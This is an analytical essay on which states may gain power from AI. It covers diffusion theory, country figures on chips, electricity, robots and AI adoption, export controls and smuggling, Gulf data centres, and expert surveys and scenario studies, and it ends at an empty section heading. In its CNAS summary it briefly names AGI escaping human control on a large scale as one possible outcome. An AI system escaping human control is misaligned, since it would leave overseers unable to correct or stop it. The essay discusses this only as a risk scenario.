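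Commercial demand tends to speed up the spread of a technology. In the nineteenth century merchants wanted railways as much as generals did, so most European states soon had them, and railways alone could not give any of them a lasting advantage. Prussia was the first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph to move and command armies quickly, and other armies then copied it. If military AI remains similar to commercial AI, a lead in it may be just as brief. Australia, Israel and other rich countries with small populations would have the most reason to adopt it, because they have the money to replace soldiers with machines.

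The theory is easier to apply after the event than before. Horowitz acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt an innovation until it has tried.

### What so few cases can show

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample for testing a theory of which country gains most. Suppose a good theory picks the right country four times out of five, and a worthless one picks it half the time. Three correct picks in a row would be about four times as likely from the good theory, since $0.8^3$ is about 0.51 and $0.5^3$ is 0.125. Someone who began at even odds that a theory was good should then be about 80 percent confident in it after three correct picks.

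Ding's cases justify less confidence than that. Britain fits both accounts, Broadberry gives a different explanation for the United States, and Ding knew the outcomes before deciding which technologies had mattered. Drezner objects that the theory is of little use for prediction unless people can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that researchers can use patents to estimate whether a technology is general-purpose, by counting how many different fields mention it. That is a reasonable start, but AI already has so many uses that recognising it as a general-purpose technology is hardly the main difficulty.

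Ding also studies computing in a larger group of countries, which helps with the small sample. But that test is about whether training more software engineers helps computers spread. It doesn't show that their spread makes a state more powerful.

Germany and Japan both led important new industries without becoming the most productive economy, which is good evidence against the simplest form of the leading-industry account. It is much less certain that engineering education explains which economy became the most productive, or that the next technology will take as long to spread as earlier ones.

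### An AI that does the work of adoption

Electricity spread slowly, in part because factories had to be reorganized to use it well. Early users replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half about 20 years later. Pruet and colleagues think people may be at a similar early stage in learning to use AI.

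But a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might redesign the factory and train the staff. That would remove the shortage of skilled people at the centre of Ding's theory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in the debate by Drezner and colleagues, asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies would adopt human-level AI faster than they take on new employees. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and each copy could have the skills of all the others. An employer would also know what it was getting, whereas hiring a person is risky. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. In this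 view, adoption is slow mostly because AI cannot yet do the work.

The comparison with immigrants is good but incomplete. A new employee usually takes an existing job, much as the first electric motors replaced the steam engine. Reorganising a hospital or an army around thousands of AI workers is harder, and some of the obstacles are unrelated to skill. The Royal Navy had plenty of able people who could have worked out what aircraft carriers were for. AI could draw up an excellent plan for a navy without battleships, but the admirals would still have to accept it. The law may also require doctors to sign prescriptions, and a factory may wait years for a larger power connection.

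*What will be left for us to work on?*, an article from the "normal technology" camp, distinguishes four stages: improvements in AI models, products that use them, people's first attempts to use those products, and slower changes in how people work. Programmers, for example, benefited so much from language models because companies built coding agents on them. AI could shorten all four stages, since it can also write the products and teach people to use them. It would probably shorten the last one least, because that stage depends on people giving up jobs, status or control.

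Faster adoption might not favour the state that built the AI. If anyone could rent it, a country with few engineers could catch up without spending decades training them, and the American advantage in software skills that Ding describes would matter less. Chips, electricity and a government willing to let AI do the work would matter more. If the leading state did not let other countries use its best AI, it could have both the early lead described in the older account and the economy-wide gains described in Ding's at the same time. No state in these cases had both so quickly, and models of compounding leads are most worrying in this situation.

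Patel doubts that one company could keep such a lead for long, even if its AI learned from every job it did. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. Competitors have also quickly copied earlier advances. This evidence is about companies competing in a fairly open market, so it would be weaker if a government kept the best models secret.

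### Telling the accounts apart now

The United States has both the leading AI companies and a large supply of software engineers, so its success alone would not show whether Ding or the leading-industry account is right. Countries with only one of these advantages would provide better evidence. If Ding is right, productivity should grow faster in a country that rents its AI but uses it in most of its hospitals, shops, factories and offices than in one that builds better models but uses them in only a few industries. If the leading-industry account is right, the country with the better models should pull ahead even if its other businesses use AI no more than businesses elsewhere.

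Researchers would have to measure output per hour outside the AI industry, since spending on data centres can raise a country's GDP before other industries become more productive. If productivity rose across many industries within two or three years of a new model's release, including in countries with few trained engineers, AI would be removing the delay that Ding's account depends on. Patel suggests watching what customers spend, and expects them to pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that could do the work of office staff. Spending on that scale would be a good sign that AI had become useful enough to spread quickly, but the sellers' home country and the buyers' countries could divide the gains in very different ways.

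## Country figures on chips, electricity, factories and AI use

The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs 59 percent of the world's new factory robots. The United Arab Emirates has the highest proportion of people who use AI. Which of these states is ahead depends on what is scarcest. Some of the figures are much less reliable than they look.

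The compute shares for the United States and China in the table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimated in October 2026 where the AI chips sold since 2022 had ended up, using customs records and data on Chinese production. The European share comes from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG. The electricity figures are in terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2024, rounded from national statistics that the energy research group Ember compiles.

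The robot counts for 2025 come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and a Chinese-language article by 李 (2026), *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*. The figures for robots per 10,000 factory workers come from the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*. The last column comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. A dash marks missing data.

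| | AI compute, % of world | Electricity, TWh | New factory robots | Robots per 10,000 factory workers | People using AI, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4,400 | 38,500 | 307 | 31.3 |
| China | 10 | 10,100 | 354,000 | 166 | 16.4 |
| Taiwan | – | 300 | – | 302 | 31.8 |
| South Korea | – | 600 | – | 1,220 | 37.1 |
| Japan | – | 1,000 | 36,200 | 446 | 22.5 |
| European Union | under 5 | 2,700 | – | – | – |
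| Britain | – | 300 | – | – | 42.2 |
| India | – | 2,000 | – | – | 17.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 200 | – | – | 70.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 400 | – | – | 29.4 |
| Singapore | – | under 100 | – | 818 | 63.4 |
| Israel | – | under 100 | – | – | 38.1 |

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI put the United States' share of the world's AI compute in May 2025 at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. A later figure of 10 percent for China probably reflects a change of method more than a real decline. The older figures came from a list of large computer clusters, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of that data as a lower bound because it includes only systems that researchers could verify.

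Customs records cover far more chips, but they can miss chips that nobody declares. Trade data can also list goods under a place where companies do business rather than the place where they use the goods. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia recorded 18 percent of its revenue under Singapore because customers had billing addresses there, although less than 2 percent came from buyers who took delivery there.

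Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent when it counts the electric power chips draw rather than the computing they do. Less efficient chips raise a country's share on that measure.

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. It also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This count is nearly useless for comparing AI power, because a small building that hosts company websites counts as much as the world's largest AI site. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

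Smuggling makes the Chinese total especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If the highest estimate is right, the total is closer to 3 million.

The researchers estimated these figures in two ways. One method starts from allegations that chips left the legal supply chain, and the other from the number of sellers in China and how much they sold. The ranges overlap substantially, which Epoch AI says they should because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and then be sold. Trade statistics are consistent with smuggling on this scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of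 servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

### Location, ownership and control

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The similarity to the 72 percent of AI compute located in the United States is a coincidence, because some of the five companies' chips are in Europe and Asia, and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

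Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link countries to 137 positions in the AI supply chain in two ways, by company headquarters and by territory. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of them, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam's own companies hold one position, while four are on its territory, including plants that test and package chips. They add that neither connection is enough to establish government control.

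Tables of compute by location count an American company's data centre in Malaysia as Malaysian capacity, although Malaysia may have the least say over how it is used. Malaysia can tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its electricity. But the company chooses the customers and can switch off their access from abroad, and the US government decides whether the company can send replacement chips. The customers might be Chinese, since Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they could not legally import.

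According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier models rent the chips they train on rather than own them. For a government planning for a crisis, the location of the chips probably matters most, because soldiers can guard a building and courts can give its owner orders. In ordinary times, the owner of the chips has more influence.

### Chip production and export controls

The United States uses most AI chips but makes few of them. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, mostly to American designs. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, exports in the first two months of 2026 grew 62 percent year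 on year for Taiwan and 105 percent for South Korea.

These positions give Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands more influence than their shares of compute alone would, but each can block chip production much more easily than it can make chips alone. TSMC could stop supplying Nvidia, but it could not run advanced factories for long without Dutch machines and American software.

Totals for all chips don't show how many are advanced. China exported $177 billion of chips in the first half of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier. James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, explains that higher memory prices inflated the increase and that the average exported chip was worth about a dollar. An advanced AI chip, by comparison, costs tens of thousands of dollars.

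Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, therefore has to use older manufacturing processes, and it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

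Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia should produce about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, because it should have about 11 times as much usable memory and get about 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could make, it would still reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei plans to improve its chips by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip to use this technique is not due until 2030.

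In 2025, the Trump administration loosened American policy by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 isn't Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese chip matches it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so importing the stored chips would add about 30 percent to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Chinese companies clearly want H200s. The unofficial price of a server with eight of them roughly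 tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000), and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the rules allow.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that exports keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Beijing seems to agree, since it is accepting slower AI progress now to protect its own chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones. But if Epoch AI's forecasts are right, this choice will hold back Chinese AI considerably for the rest of the decade. US export controls have clearly slowed China's acquisition of compute, but it will be much harder to tell before the 2030s whether they also speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

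China can apply pressure of its own through rare earths, which are needed to make chipmaking equipment, motors and weapons. It refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, then suspended many of the controls in a deal with the United States. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions, because it uses far more semiconductors in the goods it makes.

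### The gap between American and Chinese models

The gap between the US and China is much smaller in models than in chips. According to BestHub, which repeats Stanford's findings, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026.

A gap of 2.7 percent sounds negligible, but the number means little without its scale. Stanford's previous report used ratings from a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the new figure also uses them, and the leading models score around 1,500, the American lead is about 40 points. The ratings follow a formula from chess, in which a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share

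$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the votes. A lead of 40 points gives 56 percent. That is a modest advantage, but these votes mostly concern short conversations, in which good models are hard to tell apart. They would not reveal that one model can finish a week's engineering work while the other gives up after a day.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is better measured in time. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The true gap may be larger, since the leading American companies wait a while before releasing their stronger models. A seven-month lead could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, but hardly at all if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did.

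Counts of models are a worse guide, because one widely useful model can matter more than a dozen that interest only researchers. Segal cites 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

The power a country gets from AI depends on both the quality of its models and how many copies it has the compute to run. If American and Chinese models were equally good and equally efficient, the United States could still run about seven times as many AI workers. China also trails in AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although low Chinese prices and free models explain part of the gap.

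### Electricity

China's electricity generation grew by about 600 TWh in 2024, roughly South Korea's total output, while American generation grew by a little over 100 TWh. China's increase was also larger than the electricity used that year by all the world's data centres, which the International Energy Agency estimated at about 415 TWh.

China, however, is short of chips. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, while a server with actual H100s needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If all the AI chips in the United States ran constantly at 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they would use about 140 TWh a year, or 3 percent of American generation. China's chips, at Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts, would use about 30 TWh, or 0.3 percent of Chinese generation. These rough figures leave out cooling, but they suggest that China could power ten times as many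 chips as it has now before AI took the same share of its electricity as in the United States.

A country with abundant power can partly make up for poor chips by running more of them, but only if enough chips have been produced. China has built a great deal of computing capacity near cheap power in its western provinces under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that the programme aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, and that China had 633 large data centres in 2023. Those figures include much ordinary computing as well as AI.

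Annual generation is also a poor measure of how soon a country can power a new data centre. An American developer may wait years for a grid connection or a gas turbine even though the country has plenty of electricity. A site that constantly draws 1 gigawatt needs about 8.8 TWh a year, which is a tiny fraction of American generation but more than many local grids can spare. About seven such sites would use as much electricity as Singapore generates.

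### Robots and factories

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, nine times as many as American factories did. Chinese suppliers provided 55 percent of them, so China depends much less on foreign suppliers for robots than for AI chips. Installations rose 12 percent in the United States and fell 19 percent in Japan. They fell 11 percent in the European Union (Popa, 2026, *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*).

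China had 43.5 percent of the world's industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Relative to its workforce, however, China ranks 22nd, with 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea. A year earlier, the IFR had ranked China third, with 470. The ratio fell because China's statistics office revised its data to show a larger factory workforce, as The Robot Report notes. Density is the better measure of how automated a country's factories are, although it depends heavily on labour statistics. The total number of robots matters more when comparing how much countries can build without workers.

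Most industrial robots are arms that weld, paint or move parts. Each counts as one robot, whether it lifts car bodies or places components on a circuit board. Few could do an unfamiliar job, as the robots in the economic models would have to. There are also far too few of them. The small country in the invented example needed close to 100 million robots to overtake its larger rival, but only about 5 million industrial robots work in factories worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

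Robot production may still be a useful sign of future capacity. If AI made general-purpose robots worth building, a country that already makes motors, gearboxes, batteries and sensors cheaply could expand production faster. China has a clear advantage in making these parts, and Japan, South Korea and Germany have much of the necessary expertise.

### People, firms and governments that use AI

Microsoft estimates that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 17.8 percent worldwide and 31.3 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st. The same measure gives a completely different order by number of users, with about 170 million in India, 160 million in China, 70 million in the United States and 6 million in the Emirates.

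Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI from anonymous data on the use of its own products, adjusted for the devices people have, internet access and population. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe once in three months counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. It notes in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) that the measure leaves out AI inside other software and that some countries get a regional average. The regional average explains why 12 West African countries, including Ghana and Nigeria, all have a share of 10.1 percent.

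China's figure is the most doubtful of the important ones. Microsoft estimates that it rose by only 0.1 percentage points in a quarter, while most comparable countries gained 2 or 3. A Chinese government agency, the China Internet Network Information Center, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times what Microsoft's share for that period implies. The agency uses surveys and covers a wider range of ages, and a government that promotes AI may prefer a high number. The true share could still be well above Microsoft's estimate, so it is unclear whether Americans or Chinese people are more likely to use AI.

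South Korea's figures show how fast AI use can change. The share using it rose from 25.9 percent in early 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026, and Microsoft attributes much of the increase to models that handle Korean better. Product improvements can bring in new users before schools have trained them, though using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around AI.

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In the European Union, 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Eurostat. The US Census Bureau asked firms of every size whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes in autumn 2025. When it then asked about AI use in any part of the business, about 17 percent said yes. The European and American figures are not comparable, because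 small firms use less AI and only the American survey includes the smallest. Both surveys also count every firm equally, regardless of size.

Government use is even harder to compare. Britain's National Audit Office found in late 2023 that 37 percent of the 87 public bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. American civilian agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024. In February 2025, a district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" to process documents and requests from the public. These counts do not measure how much work AI did or how well it did it, and no common survey covers the countries in the table. This gap is serious because state capacity depends heavily on how well officials use the technology.

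### China's policy of spreading AI

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published "AI Plus", a plan to use AI in science, manufacturing, consumer goods, public services and government. The target is for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though the plan does not specify how officials should measure this. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research toward physical uses and treats robots as a main source of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

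The strategy suits China because its workforce is shrinking, its factories can use AI to inspect parts and guide machines, and many of these tasks need only a small model that runs on modest chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other goals. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists many AI engineers and low-cost models among China's strengths. If using a technology widely matters more than inventing it, as Jeffrey Ding argues, China could do well while remaining several months behind the frontier.

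The evidence that the policy works is mixed. Robot installations have grown quickly since Beijing launched a national robotics strategy ten years ago, and the IFR's president gives the strategy much of the credit. But rising wages would have encouraged factories to automate anyway. A numerical target also gives local officials a reason to overstate adoption, since a factory that buys an AI system but doesn't use it would still count toward the province's 70 percent.

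Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, which makes them easy to adopt at home and abroad. A study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, found that Chinese models made up 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a weak measure of use, because a hospital might download a model once and use it for thousands of patients, while an automated test might download the same model every night.

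According to the Associated Press, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. American companies restrict or withhold their services in all four countries, so these shares may reflect a lack of alternatives more than DeepSeek's appeal. DeepSeek was also unusually popular in parts of Africa, where a free product matters more. Some richer users have chosen Chinese models too. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages that builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive has said the company relies heavily on Qwen for customer service.

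China gains only limited power from this, because Beijing cannot control a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Its influence grows more slowly and less directly, as engineers abroad learn to work with Chinese models. Users may also absorb the Chinese government's version of events from the models' answers, and Chinese chips might later sell better because the models run well on them. American companies also lose sales that would otherwise help pay for more chips.

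### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have land, money and cheap energy, and they want to use them to build computing capacity. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI. Running constantly at full power, the campus would use about 44 TWh a year, around a quarter of the electricity the Emirates generated in 2024. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has plans on a similar scale.

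The Gulf campuses depend on American export licences, so announcements are a poor measure of their capacity. In November 2025 the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus. With cooling, 35,000 such chips might draw around 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of the full Abu Dhabi campus's planned use. American companies will also operate or rent much of the capacity, so the campus may increase the Emirates' income and importance to Washington more than its independence.

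The war with Iran exposed another weakness, as data centres in Abu Dhabi are within range of Iranian missiles. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-up of compute, but could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

The Gulf's ambitions could change the ranking outside the two leading countries. Europe 2031 finds that a few very large projects elsewhere add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it forecasts for all of Europe in 2031. Its forecast for that year gives China around 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe 5 percent and the remaining countries 11 percent. That would leave the United States with 69 percent, almost the same as today.

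### Readiness indices

Several organisations combine figures like these into a single score. In 2024 Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked 188 governments by their readiness to use AI in public services and put the United States first, Singapore second, South Korea third and China 23rd. In the same year, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked China second. China's rank differs because the Oxford Insights ranking gives a lot of weight to things like data protection and good government, while Stanford's emphasises research, investment and patents.

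A small index made from the table shows how much the weights matter. It compares the United States and China on four measures (compute, electricity, new robots and the share of people using AI). On each measure, the country that is ahead scores 100, and the other's score is its figure as a percentage of the leader's.

| Weights | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All four equal | 64 | 67 |
| Compute counts double | 71 | 56 |
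| Robots count double | 53 | 73 |

Whoever makes a combined ranking can change which country comes first by changing the weights. Averaging also lets a surplus of one resource make up for a shortage of another, so an enormous supply of electricity would compensate for having hardly any chips. Bad data can distort the ranking too. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Stanford HAI counts for the entire world, evidently because it includes clusters that companies have only planned.

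### How the bottleneck changes the ranking

If chips are the main limit, the United States leads and China is a distant second. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands then matter more than much larger countries because they can interrupt the supply. The rank of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates depends on how many chips the US government lets them buy. H200 prices in China have tripled, which suggests that chips are the limit there now.

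Electricity would become the limit if chip production kept growing faster than power plants and grids. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and no country's electricity supply grows nearly that fast. More efficient chips will make up part of the difference. China would be in the best position if it could obtain the chips, and the Gulf states would gain because they can build power plants quickly and few people would object. Japan, Taiwan and Singapore would fall behind because they import nearly all their fuel. In the United States, much would depend on how quickly local authorities approved new power lines and plants.

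If AI could do most office work but robots were scarce, China would lead by a wide margin, because it has both the machines and the largest industrial workforce. Extra AI workers would be worth most in the country with the most people, as in the invented example, so the US government would have to decide whether to let American AI companies sell to Chinese factories. South Korea, Japan and Germany would also do better than their shares of compute suggest.

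Adoption would matter most if good models were cheap and available everywhere. Singapore and the Emirates have the highest rates of AI use, and both have governments that can reorganise public services quickly. Their small populations limit how much power abroad they could gain from AI, though it could make them considerably richer and easier to govern. India could gain more in total from a modest rise in productivity across its large economy, but it would need to get AI into farms, small shops and local government offices, where AI use is hardest to measure.

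## Surveys, scenarios and predictions about which states gain first

Experts disagree about which resource will be scarcest, and therefore about which states will gain. Those who expect chips to stay scarce usually favour the United States, while those who think factories or wide use will matter more give China better odds. Few predict a winner unconditionally, and their conditions are often easier to check than their predictions, which mostly concern technology that doesn't exist yet.

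### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports a survey of more than 350 foreign policy specialists from around the world with knowledge of AI, security studies, governance, civil society or law. Each used a slider from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated the ability to build frontier models would be in 2035. Forty-six percent expected it to stay with two or three actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

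Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60. An average would hide this, because if half of a group answered 20 and half answered 80, the average would be 50, which nobody chose. The Council suggests that the experts may disagree about scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more compute and data, or about what it means for frontier AI to spread.

Different ideas of "spread" could explain a lot of the split. By 2035 dozens of countries will probably be able to build a model as good as today's best, even if only two or three can match the best model of 2035. The Council treated the frontier as advancing over time. But a person who pictured a fixed level of ability and one who pictured the leading edge could agree about the future and still answer at opposite ends of the scale.

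The split is also close to even. A random sample of 350 people would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random.

The question leaves out which states would have the capability. "Two or three actors" could mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, or the United States and China. "Dozens" could include many companies in those same two countries. The question also covers only the ability to build frontier AI, so an expert who thought using AI mattered more than inventing it could not say so.

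The experts agreed much more about rules. Over 80 percent scored the likely coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 out of 100, and the median was 29. They also predicted how certain events would change the number of frontier developers:

- More than 60 percent thought that capability would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading AI company, or if AI caused a serious accident.
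- 53 percent expected the same from a conflict between the United States and China, and 43 percent from a binding international treaty.
- More than 65 percent thought that capability would spread if someone released a major frontier model as open source, or if poorer countries pooled their compute.

The answer about treaties has a precedent, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also limited the number of states with nuclear weapons. Open release is the first event to watch, because Chinese companies have openly released many strong models, though these have trailed the best American models by months.

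The totals are weak grounds for a firm prediction, because the respondents had low confidence in their answers and, as Tetlock found, experts have a poor record at political forecasting. The survey is better evidence that specialists have no shared expectation about who will be able to build frontier AI.

In the best-known AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus, users predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, but not in which country. A question about the country would be hard to settle because a military might keep its system secret, or an American company might train its model in Abu Dhabi. It would be easier to score a question about how many months the best Chinese model will trail the best American one at the end of 2028, and the answer would be more useful to a government.

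### How researchers build scenarios

A scenario study describes several possible futures, rather than only the most likely one, so that governments can prepare for more than one. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and whom it strengthens. One state can pull far ahead if only a few actors can build AGI, but power may move to smaller states or groups outside government if many can. The eight scenarios are illustrations, so the number that end well for the United States is not an estimate of its chances of a good outcome.

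The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, early 2026, a reprint) starts from three disagreements: whether AI will reach superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's), whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight combinations. Many confident predictions depend on a particular answer to all three questions, so this framework is a useful check on them. If each of those answers has an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 34 percent.

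CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) simply assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then asks what would happen between the United States and China. Its method is "informed speculation", based on the history of their rivalry and on research in international relations. It proposes five ways in which AGI could change the balance:

1. It raises economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It gives a state more influence over the information people see worldwide.
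3. It provides new military capabilities.
4. It escapes human control on a large scale.
5. It changes politics, at home or abroad.

The last two could easily weaken the state that built the AGI. CNAS also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to find tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, and there might sometimes be none.

The study then follows the rivalry through four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. These phases could blur if AGI arrived gradually or in secret. The study recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. But CNAS doubts that China is aiming for AGI in the way Silicon Valley is. Beijing has made AGI a higher priority but not its main goal, and may never do so. If that is right, the two countries are partly competing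 for different things.

### A model of dependence

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) drew cause-and-effect diagrams to show how a country gains AI power and how an enemy could take it away. They have not yet turned the diagrams into a simulation, so they make no numerical predictions and name no winner. In the diagrams, a country that adds chips soon runs short of something else, such as electricity, water or skilled workers. Each takes a different amount of time to expand, so growth is fast at first and then levels off. Buying from abroad delays the slowdown but makes the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

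They measure the dependence as a ratio:

$$\text{AI sovereignty}=\frac{\text{compute the country controls}}{\text{all the compute it can use}}$$

A similar ratio applies to frontier models. Suppose one country owns 10 units of compute and rents 90 from abroad, while another owns 30 and rents none. The renter can use more than three times as much compute, but its sovereignty is 10 percent, compared with 100 percent for the owner. If the chance of losing all the rented compute is below about 78 percent, the renter still has more on average. But that average is misleading because a supplier is most likely to cut off the compute in a crisis, when the renter needs it most.

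In the model, a country's AI power depends on its total compute, which leaves out how well its companies and officials use it. The model deals better with the physical vulnerability of data centres, which Clancy and Naugle compare to the airfields and missile silos that Cold War planners listed as targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A country with data centres on its own territory may be less exposed to a foreign supplier's decisions, but a nearby enemy can still attack them.

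### How the 2021 predictions have aged

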